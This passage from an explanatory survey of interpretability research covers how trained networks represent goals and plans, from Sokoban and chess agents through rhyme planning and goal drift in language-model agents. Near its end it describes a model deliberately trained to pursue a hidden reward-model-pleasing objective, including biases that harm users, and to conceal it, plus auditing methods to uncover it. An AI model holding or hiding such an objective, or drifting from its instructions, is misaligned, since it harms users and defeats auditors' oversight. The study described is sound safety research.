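In the comments on the essay, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that trained systems would contain a search of this kind. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so most of its ability would have to come from heuristics that suggest which plans to consider. Those heuristics may work only for the original target. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose methods for judging whether a move helps to win would be of little use if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible.

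Wentworth replied that a search can generate heuristics for new targets by ignoring some constraints. The heuristic in the A* example ignored the wall and counted the columns and rows to the cheese. When the cheese moves to a1, the planner can recalculate these distances the same way. Wentworth also pointed out that people can take on very different tasks, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, which suggests that they have a search process that accepts new targets.

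Shah asked what would happen to the part of the system that normally chooses those targets. Wentworth replied that one could fix only the outermost search and let it keep setting its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained system could have this structure, but still expected search to matter less than skills specific to the training tasks.

The experiments give the proposal only limited support. Editing the maze network's cheese channels redirects the mouse and leaves much of its ability to get around walls intact. But those channels specify only a location, and the redirection is unreliable away from the mouse's usual route. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes edits that changed the plans of a network playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but changing a plan is not the same as giving the network a new target. In the Craftax agent,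 researchers found no long-term reasoning they could retarget.

These are small networks trained on narrow tasks, so they are weak evidence about the much more capable systems Wentworth had in mind. A stronger test would be to give an agent a target it had never pursued in training and compare its success with that of an agent trained for that target.

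## Tracing how a network turns a target into a plan

An agent with information about the cheese's location must still work out which turn leads there. In a hand-built planner such as A*, an engineer can point to the lines of code that do this. A trained network has no such lines, so researchers look for the same step in its activations and weights. One of their most detailed accounts is of a network that plays Sokoban.

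### A network that learned Sokoban from rewards

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto marked *goal squares*. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a goal square. It loses 1 for taking a box off a goal square and 0.1 for every step.

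The network is a *Deep Repeating ConvLSTM* (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, each with 32 channels that hold a value for every square of the board. A layer updates each square mainly from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same small grid of weights (a *kernel*) everywhere on the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a *tick*. It also keeps its activations from one move to the next, so it can continue an unfinished plan.

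Training was *model-free*, meaning the network got rewards but no world model to plan with, yet it behaves as if it plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that making the network wait for six steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%, whereas waiting would not help a fixed set of reflexes.

### Reading the plan with probes

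In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for the plan itself. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Either answer can be "never" if the event won't happen. Because both predictions are about the future, the researchers could label a square only after watching the rest of the episode.

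Each probe received only one layer's 32 activations for the square it was making a prediction about. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the activations for the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store each part of the plan in the activations for the square it concerns. The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to goal squares.

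To see how these routes form, the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of the agent's later moves improved over those ticks. In individual levels, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from goal squares, several at a time. Sometimes a route ran into an obstacle and a longer one replaced it.

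Bush and colleagues then edited the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. To the squares on the short route they added the probe's vector for "never", and to the first square of the long route they added the vector for the direction that leads along it. They left the rest of the long route alone. An edit counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route:

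| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure covers 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The random vectors did surprisingly well, and their results varied greatly between vectors, perhaps because any large disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. The best evidence therefore comes from the third layer, where edits to the box's route succeeded about 20 times as often as random ones. In the examples shown, the network also filled in the rest of the long route itself, as we'd expect if it computes its plan from the edited values.

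At about the same time, Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on another DRC network and tested them on much harder levels. Their probe for box pushes predicted more than 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead. Editing the plan for a single box changed its next push as intended in 49% of cases, or 82.5% if a change to any other direction counted. When the editing stopped, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it, so the edits had apparently changed its plan but not its goal.

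### Channels that mark the path

A probe combines many activations, so it can't show how the network produces them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 of the network's channels without a probe and found that many of them directly encode the plan. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Twenty channels mark box pushes in a single direction, ten mark the agent's own moves, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the *path channels*.

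They tested these labels by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. There are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%.

They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 99.7% with four channels that hold only the next action. The higher figure is less interesting because those four channels feed almost directly into the output, while an edit to a box channel has to pass through the rest of the plan first.

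Since each channel has a simple meaning, the kernels that connect them are also readable:

1. Some kernels respond to boxes and goal squares in the image, and start short pieces of path next to them.
2. *Extension kernels* lengthen each piece by one square at a time, forward from a box and backward from a goal square. Kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn a corner.
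3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same extension kernels carry these back along the path and erase it.
4. Where a square has pushes in two directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left. The researchers call this *winner-takes-all*.

The second step contains part of a world model. A kernel that extends a "box right" path one square to the right encodes that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right.

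### A small grid by hand

Suppose the board looks like this:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | | agent | | | |
| **3** | | box | | | wall |
| **2** | | | wall | wall | |
| **1** | | | | goal | |

The working route takes the box down to b1 and then right to d1. If the agent instead pushed the box right along row 3, the box would get stuck at d3.

We can follow the two routes with whole numbers in place of the network's continuous values, treating corners like straight lines. The box adds 1 to each push from its own square, and this 1 spreads forward along the route by one square per round. The goal square adds 1 to the push that would land a box on it, and this spreads backward. The wall at e3 has a value of −2, which also spreads backward, along the route that runs into it. The value of each push is the sum of what has reached it:

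| Round | b3 right | c3 right | d3 right | b3 down | b2 down | b1 right | c1 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two pushes from b3 are tied for the first two rounds. In round 3, the wall's −2 reaches b3 along one route and the goal square's 1 reaches it along the other. Pushing right is now worth −1 and pushing down is worth 2, so winner-takes-all leaves only the push down.

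The agent has to stand above the box to push it down. In the real network, an "agent down" channel copies the "box down" channel shifted up by one square. Here that puts "down" on b4, where the agent is standing, so the agent moves down.

Suppose the goal square is d3 instead. The route along row 3 ends there, before the wall, and the goal square's 1 starts at c3 and reaches b3 after one round. Pushing right is worth 2 and pushing down is worth 1. The agent needs to get to a3 to push the box right, so its first move is left instead of down. Only the location of the goal square, which is the run-time target information, has changed. The fixed part, that boxes belong on goal squares, is at least partly in the kernels that start paths at those squares.

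### Testing the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning step by making the negative values at a wall positive. In one level, the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated this on 512 levels, in cases where part of a plan had faded next to a negative value. The edit prevented the fading 85.1% of the time in channels for distant moves, but 48.9% of the time in channels for moves within about the next ten steps. They attribute the lower figure to other functions of negative values in those channels, such as suppressing a rival push. To test winner-takes-all, they removed the kernels that connect "box down" and "box right" in a level with two equally good routes. Both routes stayed active.

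Knowing the mechanism also let researchers repair a failure. On large zigzag levels, the network's plans fade before they are complete, and it fails on boards bigger than 15 × 15. Multiplying the weights that maintain its plans by 1.2 let it solve zigzags of up to 25 × 25, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, counting the outer walls.

Four other networks from separate training runs had similar channels and kernels, so the mechanism isn't specific to one run. But the researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they can't explain when the agent leaves one box to work on another.

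### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a hand-written search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network processes the board position once and gives a probability for every legal move. They asked whether the network considers its own later moves before choosing the first.

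The researchers used 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network has a separate set of activations for each square of the board, so if it looks ahead to the rook move, the activations for h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

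To test this, the researchers changed each position slightly so that the best move was different, ran the network on the changed position, and copied the activations for one square into the original run. In the tenth layer, doing this to the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among squares with no obvious role averaged only 0.55.

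The network is a transformer, which moves information between squares with components called *attention heads*. One head often carries information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe also predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

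These puzzles are a favourable sample, because the researchers kept only hard positions that the network gets right. They also looked at just one line of play in each. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), reported that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play, but that this depends heavily on the position.

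A network can contain a correct plan and still output the wrong move, so a prediction based on the plan in its middle layers can fail. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles where the winning move appeared at a middle layer but the final output was a different move. The network still showed signs of look-ahead, but its late layers shifted towards safer moves, and most of the solutions began with a check or a capture and involved a sacrifice. Adding a vector that reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats restored the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

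### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Because a language model produces text one token at a time, it could instead write the line without a plan and look for a rhyme at the end. When they gave the model a first line about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", it replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

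The researchers trained a second, more interpretable model to imitate Haiku's internal calculations using *features*, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. At the line break, before Haiku had written a word of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Suppressing the "rabbit" features in Haiku itself made it end the line with "habit" instead, and the words in the middle of the line changed to fit. In one example, changing the planned word affected the ending only if the researchers made the change at the line break.

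They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The next line ended with that word 70% of the time, often with a different sentence leading up to it. So the planned word works as a small target that affects the choice of earlier words. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or their method misses some of its plans.

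Results from other models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning of rhymes in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used a stricter test on three families of models, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. When they replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B produced the other poem's rhyme 63% of the time. The replacement had almost no effect on the other models, because they still used the last word of the first line to choose the rhyme.

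Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, distinguish *forward planning*, in which a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, from *backward planning*, in which the representation also causes it to write a context that suits the word. They changed the rhyme features in Qwen-3 models at the end of the first line of a couplet. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest normally succeeds in rhyming about 60% of the time. The words before the rhyme changed too, but the new wording led to the new rhyme no better than the old, so the experiment showed forward planning but little sign of backward planning.

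The same models could plan over a shorter distance. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model usually writes "an", the correct article for "accountant". Suppressing the model's features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan one kind of task at a time, and that larger models plan more.

### Search or learned shortcuts?

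In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the Sokoban network doesn't do this. They couldn't find a representation of how good each plan was, and the levels where the network needed more time were not the ones that took A* longer to search.

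The mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues described a year later, in 2025, looks much more like search. The network extends several paths at once, erases those that hit obstacles and chooses among the rest. They compare the values in the path channels to a Q-function and call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that has itself learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning.

But the network normally takes the shorter route only because a shorter path takes fewer ticks to connect. It doesn't compare the routes' lengths, even though every step reduces its reward. The researchers showed this with a level that had a 13-square route and a 7-square route. When they started the network with all but the last two squares of each path already drawn, it chose the longer one. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. A planner that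 counted steps would have taken the shorter route both times.

So the network replaces one part of search, the comparison of costs, with a shortcut. The whole mechanism is still hard to describe as a collection of memorised responses, because the same few kernels build routes through levels and on board sizes that the network never saw in training. It would be reasonable to call it a limited kind of search, in which a route's value depends on whether it connects and how soon.

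The evidence for search is weaker in the other two cases. In chess, later moves affect the first move, but apart from Cruz's follow-up there is little evidence about how the network compares lines of play. Haiku had two candidate words active at once, which is a choice between targets, but nobody has shown that it works out a line for each word and compares the two lines.

The Sokoban result may also depend heavily on the network's design. Its layers have the same layout as the board and it updates them repeatedly, which suits an algorithm that extends paths square by square. The chess network also has a separate place for each square. A language model has no such map of the situations it deals with, so researchers have to find where it holds a plan before they can study how it made one. For the rhymes, that place differed even between models of similar size.

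## Tracking a stated goal inside a language model agent

A language model agent repeatedly reads a description of its situation and outputs an action, often after writing out some reasoning. Its goal is usually a plain text instruction that normally stays in the model's *context*, the text it can draw on when it produces each token. The model can therefore work out its target again before every action without having to store it. In the maze network, by contrast, training had fixed the attraction to cheese in the weights.

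Stating the goal in the input also makes probe results harder to interpret, because any layer that has processed the instruction probably contains information about the goal, whether or not the model is still following the instruction.

### How an agent can drop its instructions

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines *goal drift* as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two forms. In *commitment drift*, the goal is missing from later contexts, as might happen if the agent's software deletes old text to save space. In *binding drift*, the goal and the things it refers to are still in the context, but the model loses the link between them. For example, an agent told to delete the older of two files might still try to delete a file 200 steps later,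 but pick the newer one. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "goal drift" for a temporary subgoal that takes over, as when an agent keeps searching a topic after it has found what it needs.

A paper summarised by ScienceToStartup suggests that a model could lose a goal that is still in its context, because the words that state the goal become less accessible through attention over a long conversation. Information about the goal may persist in the activations. If so, a probe could still decode a goal that no longer affects what the model does.

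An agent's history can also affect whether it follows its instructions. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a model spends 15 steps of a simulation maximising profit. The researchers then rewrite its original instruction to make the goal minimising emissions, and run ten more steps. Because the old instruction is no longer in the context, any continued pursuit of profit must have another cause, such as the record of the model's earlier actions or the pressure that the simulation applies against whichever goal is active. Model families differed greatly in how much they drifted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals well when it could reason first.

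### A goal square in a text grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues looked for a stated goal inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model's instructions are to move an "A" through a square grid of text characters to the goal, "G", in as few steps as possible, with "#" marking walls. At each step it receives the current grid but no record of its earlier moves, so it has to find the goal and choose a route again. The researchers kept the whole grid visible because the model often ran into walls and retraced its steps when some squares were hidden.

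The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares a side and ranged from open rooms to mazes with no loops. The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It always chose an optimal move in open rooms, but only 66.6% of the time in mazes with no loops.

Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. The researchers conclude that incidental features of the grids don't drive the model's behaviour. But if the original grids already had goals in every direction, a habit of moving right would help on about as many grids as it hurt, so it wouldn't show up in the average.

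The researchers also tested the model with an object that only looked like a goal. When a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. Given two equally short routes, it took the one with a key 67.3% of the time. With the useless key present, it reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in the same grids without a key.

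Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress, as in many games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it included the fact that keys open doors and an instruction to fetch the key first if a door was in the way.

### Decoding a map from the activations

The researchers recorded activations at the last three tokens before the model began its reasoning. These tokens only mark the boundary between the prompt and the reply, so any information there about the grid must have come from earlier tokens. A probe received the activations along with the row and column of one square, and classified the square as wall, open, agent or goal. Applying the probe to every square produced a map of the grid.

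A non-linear probe with one hidden layer classified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on the 11-by-11 grids. Some of this success may not depend on the activations. If every grid has an outer wall, like the example in the prompt, 40 of the 121 squares in an 11-by-11 grid are walls that a probe could recognise from their coordinates alone. Arghal and colleagues don't report results for an untrained copy of the model, so we can't tell how much of the score is due to the model's training.

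A linear probe scored 39.1% on the 11-square grids, according to the paper. The researchers' conference poster gives 31.6% for those grids and 39.1% for the 15-square ones. They conclude from the low scores that the model encodes the grid non-linearly, but the design of the probe could also explain them. A linear probe's score for "goal" has the form

w·h + ax + by + c,

where h is the list of activations and (x, y) is the square in question. Moving one square to the right changes the score by a, whatever the activations are. So even if one activation held the goal's column and another held its row, this probe couldn't pick out the goal's square. A probe with a hidden layer could, by comparing the coordinates with the activations.

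A linear probe that predicted the goal's row and column directly would be a fairer test. The linear probe did about as well as the non-linear one at decoding the number of steps to the goal, which doesn't involve a square's coordinates. Before the model reasoned, R² was 0.42 for the linear probe and 0.40 for the non-linear one.

Even the non-linear probe's map was coarse. On the 15-square grids, it found 87% of the goal squares, but only 7% of the squares it labelled "goal" were correct. It labelled about 12 squares per grid, mostly near the real goal. The square it rated most likely was exactly right on 80% of the smallest grids and 20% of the largest, where it was still less than two steps away on average.

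### Comparing the model's moves with the decoded map

An agent with wrong information about the grid can make a bad move while still heading for the goal. Suppose the goal is directly above the agent, but the model represents it as above and to the right. Stepping right is then a mistake on the true grid and a good move on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's actual moves:

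| Grid size | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Share of true-grid mistakes that were optimal on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Average | 86.9% | 82.5% | 57.9% |

They infer that many of the model's apparent failures come from inaccurate information about the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

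Overall, though, the true grid accounts for the model's moves better than the decoded map does. On the smallest grids, 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid, compared with 61.1% on the largest. These averages imply that on the smallest grids, about 1% of all moves were right only on the decoded map and about 9% were right only on the true grid. On the largest grids, both figures are about 13%.

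Some mistakes will also look correct on a wrong map by chance. In an open area, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so nearly half of all wrong moves would look correct on a map with the goal in a random place. The study does not compare the decoded map with such maps. In grids with few walls, 88.4% or 82.4% of mistakes, depending on the density, were correct moves on the decoded map, which is hard to attribute to chance. In the mazes, where the model made mistakes most often, only 37.4% were.

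Arghal and colleagues also checked the moves against several likely positions for the agent and the goal instead of one. The decoded maps then accounted for more moves than the true grid did. This is weaker evidence, because each extra position adds another way a move could count as correct.

### How reasoning changes what a probe can read

After the model had written its reasoning, the probe's overall accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75% to 60%, and the share of goal squares it found fell from 83% to 56%.

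Another probe, a small transformer, predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5% from activations afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. It predicted sequences of five or more moves better from the earlier activations, but even then it got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time.

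The researchers think reasoning reorganises the model's information around its next action. The model may also have less need to keep a copy of the map in the last few tokens, because it can reread the grid, which is still in the context.

Okcu and colleagues, several of whom worked on the first study, followed the model's decisions more closely in a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a door. The layout never changed, so they used probes to decode the agent's position rather than the goal's. The probes identified its exact square 34.8% of the time before the model reasoned and 13.1% of the time afterwards.

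Yet the model's moves fitted the decoded information better after reasoning. The researchers estimated how good each move would be from every square, then averaged these estimates, weighted by the probe's probabilities. The *belief–action gap*, the difference between the best average score and the score of the move the model made, fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after. The size of this change is uncertain because the estimates came from the model's own choices and predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after.

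The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and made the model answer immediately. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the model clearly stated its choice in the reasoning, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

The written reasoning then strongly affects the move. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that belonged with the borrowed reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that belonged with the prompt. Even the first tenth of the borrowed reasoning had this effect, although the prompt gave the agent's real position.

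### What the edits leave open

To test whether the model uses the information that the probes decode, Arghal and colleagues moved the goal or the agent to make a second 7-square grid with a different best move, then copied activations from one run into the other. They tried three layers and four places in the text: the whole grid, only the changed squares, and the boundaries before and after the reasoning. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, but copying every layer did. When both grids had the same best move, copying left the move unchanged in all 144 attempts, so the edits hadn't simply disrupted the model.

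The success of replacing activations at every layer doesn't show where the model holds its information about the goal. Later tokens get information about the grid only through the activations at the grid tokens, so replacing all of these activations has the same effect as showing the model a different grid. At the token just before the answer, replacing the activations at every layer includes replacing the final ones, from which the model computes the answer.

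The study shows that GPT-OSS-20B usually heads for the stated goal, and that probes can read from its activations roughly where the goal is and, less reliably, what the model will do next. It doesn't show that the model uses those activations to choose its moves. The decoded map is correlated with the model's mistakes, but a third factor could explain this. For instance, a complicated grid might both blur the map and cause mistakes.

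Simpler edits do work for some choices. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), Wu and colleagues made agents choose a different tool from a menu by adding the average difference between the activations for the two tools. The models then wrote commands in the format that the new tool required. But choosing from a menu takes one step, while the grid task requires the model to combine a location with a route.

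### Predicting that an agent is about to fail

Abdelnabi and colleagues used activations to track "task drift" in 2024, according to *Drift No More?* (2025). *Goal-Drift Probes* (2026) applies a similar idea to Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, as it does household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated environment. Linear probes identified which task the agent was doing with 83.4% balanced accuracy. They also predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUC of 0.989. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

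Predictions from the agent's behaviour, from random projections of its activations and from shuffled labels were all much worse. The probes might have been detecting only how many steps had passed, which would work if failed runs tend to last longer. To test this, the researchers removed everything in the activations that varied linearly with the step number, and the AUC was still at least 0.939 in every layer. But a signal such as "past step 30" isn't linear in the step number, so some of it could remain after this control.

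The probes also worked in new conditions:

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Types of task left out of training | 0.99 on average |
| New collections of runs | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| A separate set of ALFWorld tasks | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| The same method on Llama-3-8B | 0.97 to 0.98 |

These results are good evidence that the activations predict failure, but an agent can fail without losing its goal. Suppose the task is to put a clean mug in a cabinet. One agent starts washing a plate, which suggests that it has lost the goal. Another keeps looking for the mug in the wrong rooms. Both runs fail, so a probe trained to separate failures from successes would learn to flag both.

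The researchers sorted the failures into types and found that the probe directions for different types were similar, with a cosine of at least 0.79 between any two (an angle of at most 38 degrees). They describe this as a single "about-to-fail" axis. The axis seems to reflect a task going badly more than a lost goal, because a probe for lost goals should respond to the agent with the plate but not to the one still looking for the mug.

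The probe for task identity could help distinguish the two. If it began to identify the first agent's task as washing a plate, while still identifying the second agent's task correctly, that would be much better evidence that the first agent had lost its goal. A correct reading would be weaker evidence that an agent had kept its goal, because the probe may be detecting an instruction that is still in the context.

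### Repeated attempts at the same task

A probe can also predict failure by detecting that a task is hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that solved one coding task in nine attempts out of ten and another in only one out of ten. A predictor that scores each attempt only by its task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but 0.5 within each task, because all attempts at the same task get the same score.

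They tested for this using recordings of two larger models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, which had each attempted 500 software tasks ten times. The recordings came from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), which used linear probes to decode properties of the agents' current and later programs. When attempts at the same task were compared after one to ten turns, linear probes for failure had an average AUC of only 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna, where 0.5 is chance. Probes on the activations could still identify the code repository almost perfectly.

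This doesn't refute *Goal-Drift Probes*, which looked three steps before a failure instead of near the start of a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures were easier to predict later in a run and in weaker models. When they used the behaviour of 17 models to predict failure within tasks, the AUC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Qwen2.5-7B is weak by current standards, so its failures may be easier to predict.

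Still, the test on held-out task types doesn't rule out a general signal that a task is hard, since that signal could carry over to new types. Comparing repeated attempts at each ALFWorld task would rule it out. Researchers would also have to label which failed runs involved a change of goal, since even a perfect predictor of failure within a task might only be detecting that the agent was stuck.

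*From Drift to Snap*, a small exploratory study of a larger model, suggests that an agent may drop its instructions suddenly. In 26 long dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B, violations appeared abruptly around turn 10. The timing is approximate because the study recorded activations only every five turns. If agents usually lose their goals this abruptly, a probe may detect little until just before the agent's behavior changes.

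## Looking for goals that a language model does not state

Researchers know what label to train a probe on when a goal is in the prompt, but not when training has given a language model a goal that nobody intended. In a maze, they can at least list the objects the agent might be heading for, but a language model's goal could concern anything people write about.

A goal that a language model does not state may be fixed in the weights, where correlations across inputs can't reveal it. It may also affect the model's behaviour only in some situations. If it changes the reply to one prompt in 1,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 random prompts has a 37% chance of seeing no affected replies, and needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The auditor then has to notice that the reply is odd and work out what it has in common with other odd replies.

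### A model with a planted objective

Auditors can't tell how well their methods work unless someone already knows the model's goal. So in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective. The objective was to do whatever reward models would score highly, including things users wouldn't want. A *reward model* is a network that scores replies in place of human judges, and developers often use one to train language models.

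*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the two stages of this training. First, the model learned from synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some of these biases are harmless, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as a dislike of replies that recommend seeing a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

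The resulting model had dozens of odd habits with a single explanation, which the auditor has to find. The five remaining biases are a useful test of that explanation, because the model would have a reason to act on them if it aimed at high scores, but not if it just had 47 separate habits.

Earlier success at this task depended heavily on access to the training data. Bricken and colleagues gave AI auditing agents a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations into a few features from a large learned dictionary. The agents could succeed only if the tool's training data included the documents about the Oxford paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the tool may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. Such a search would be much less helpful with a model whose goal arose by accident. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes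 that the data responsible might be extremely rare, or there might be no specific data to find.

### Turning activations into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the *natural language autoencoder* to describe activations without any labels. It uses three copies of the same language model:

1. The *target model* stays fixed. Researchers run text through it and record its activations, h, at one token in one layer.
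2. The *activation verbalizer* receives h in place of one token of a fixed prompt, and writes a description of it, z, which is less than 500 tokens long.
3. The *activation reconstructor* reads only z and produces ĥ, its estimate of the original activations.
4. The researchers calculate the rebuilding error, ‖h − ĥ‖². They train the reconstructor to reduce it by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

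Before this training, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote summaries of many pieces of text, including guesses about what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer and reconstructor first learned from these summaries. In early experiments without this stage, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

The researchers score the autoencoder's reconstructions with the R² formula. For example, if guessing the average left a squared error of 0.5, an autoencoder that scored 0.7 would leave an error of 0.15. The summaries alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

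The two networks could have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Training rewards the verbalizer only for describing things that vary. If a hidden goal changed every activation by the same amount, the reconstructor could learn to add that amount by itself, and no description would need to mention the goal. The method is therefore better suited to finding a goal at moments when it affects the model's processing than a constant tendency in the weights.

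### Why a fluent description can be false

The rebuilding error does not measure whether a description is true. Suppose a passage is about Korean historical records, and two of the activations measure how closely it relates to Korean history and to royalty, with values (1.0, 0.4). From the true description "Korean historical records", the reconstructor might produce (0.8, 0.1), with a squared error of 0.13. From the false description "a passage that names King Jungjong", it might produce (0.9, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.02. The verbalizer would then get a higher reward for the false description.

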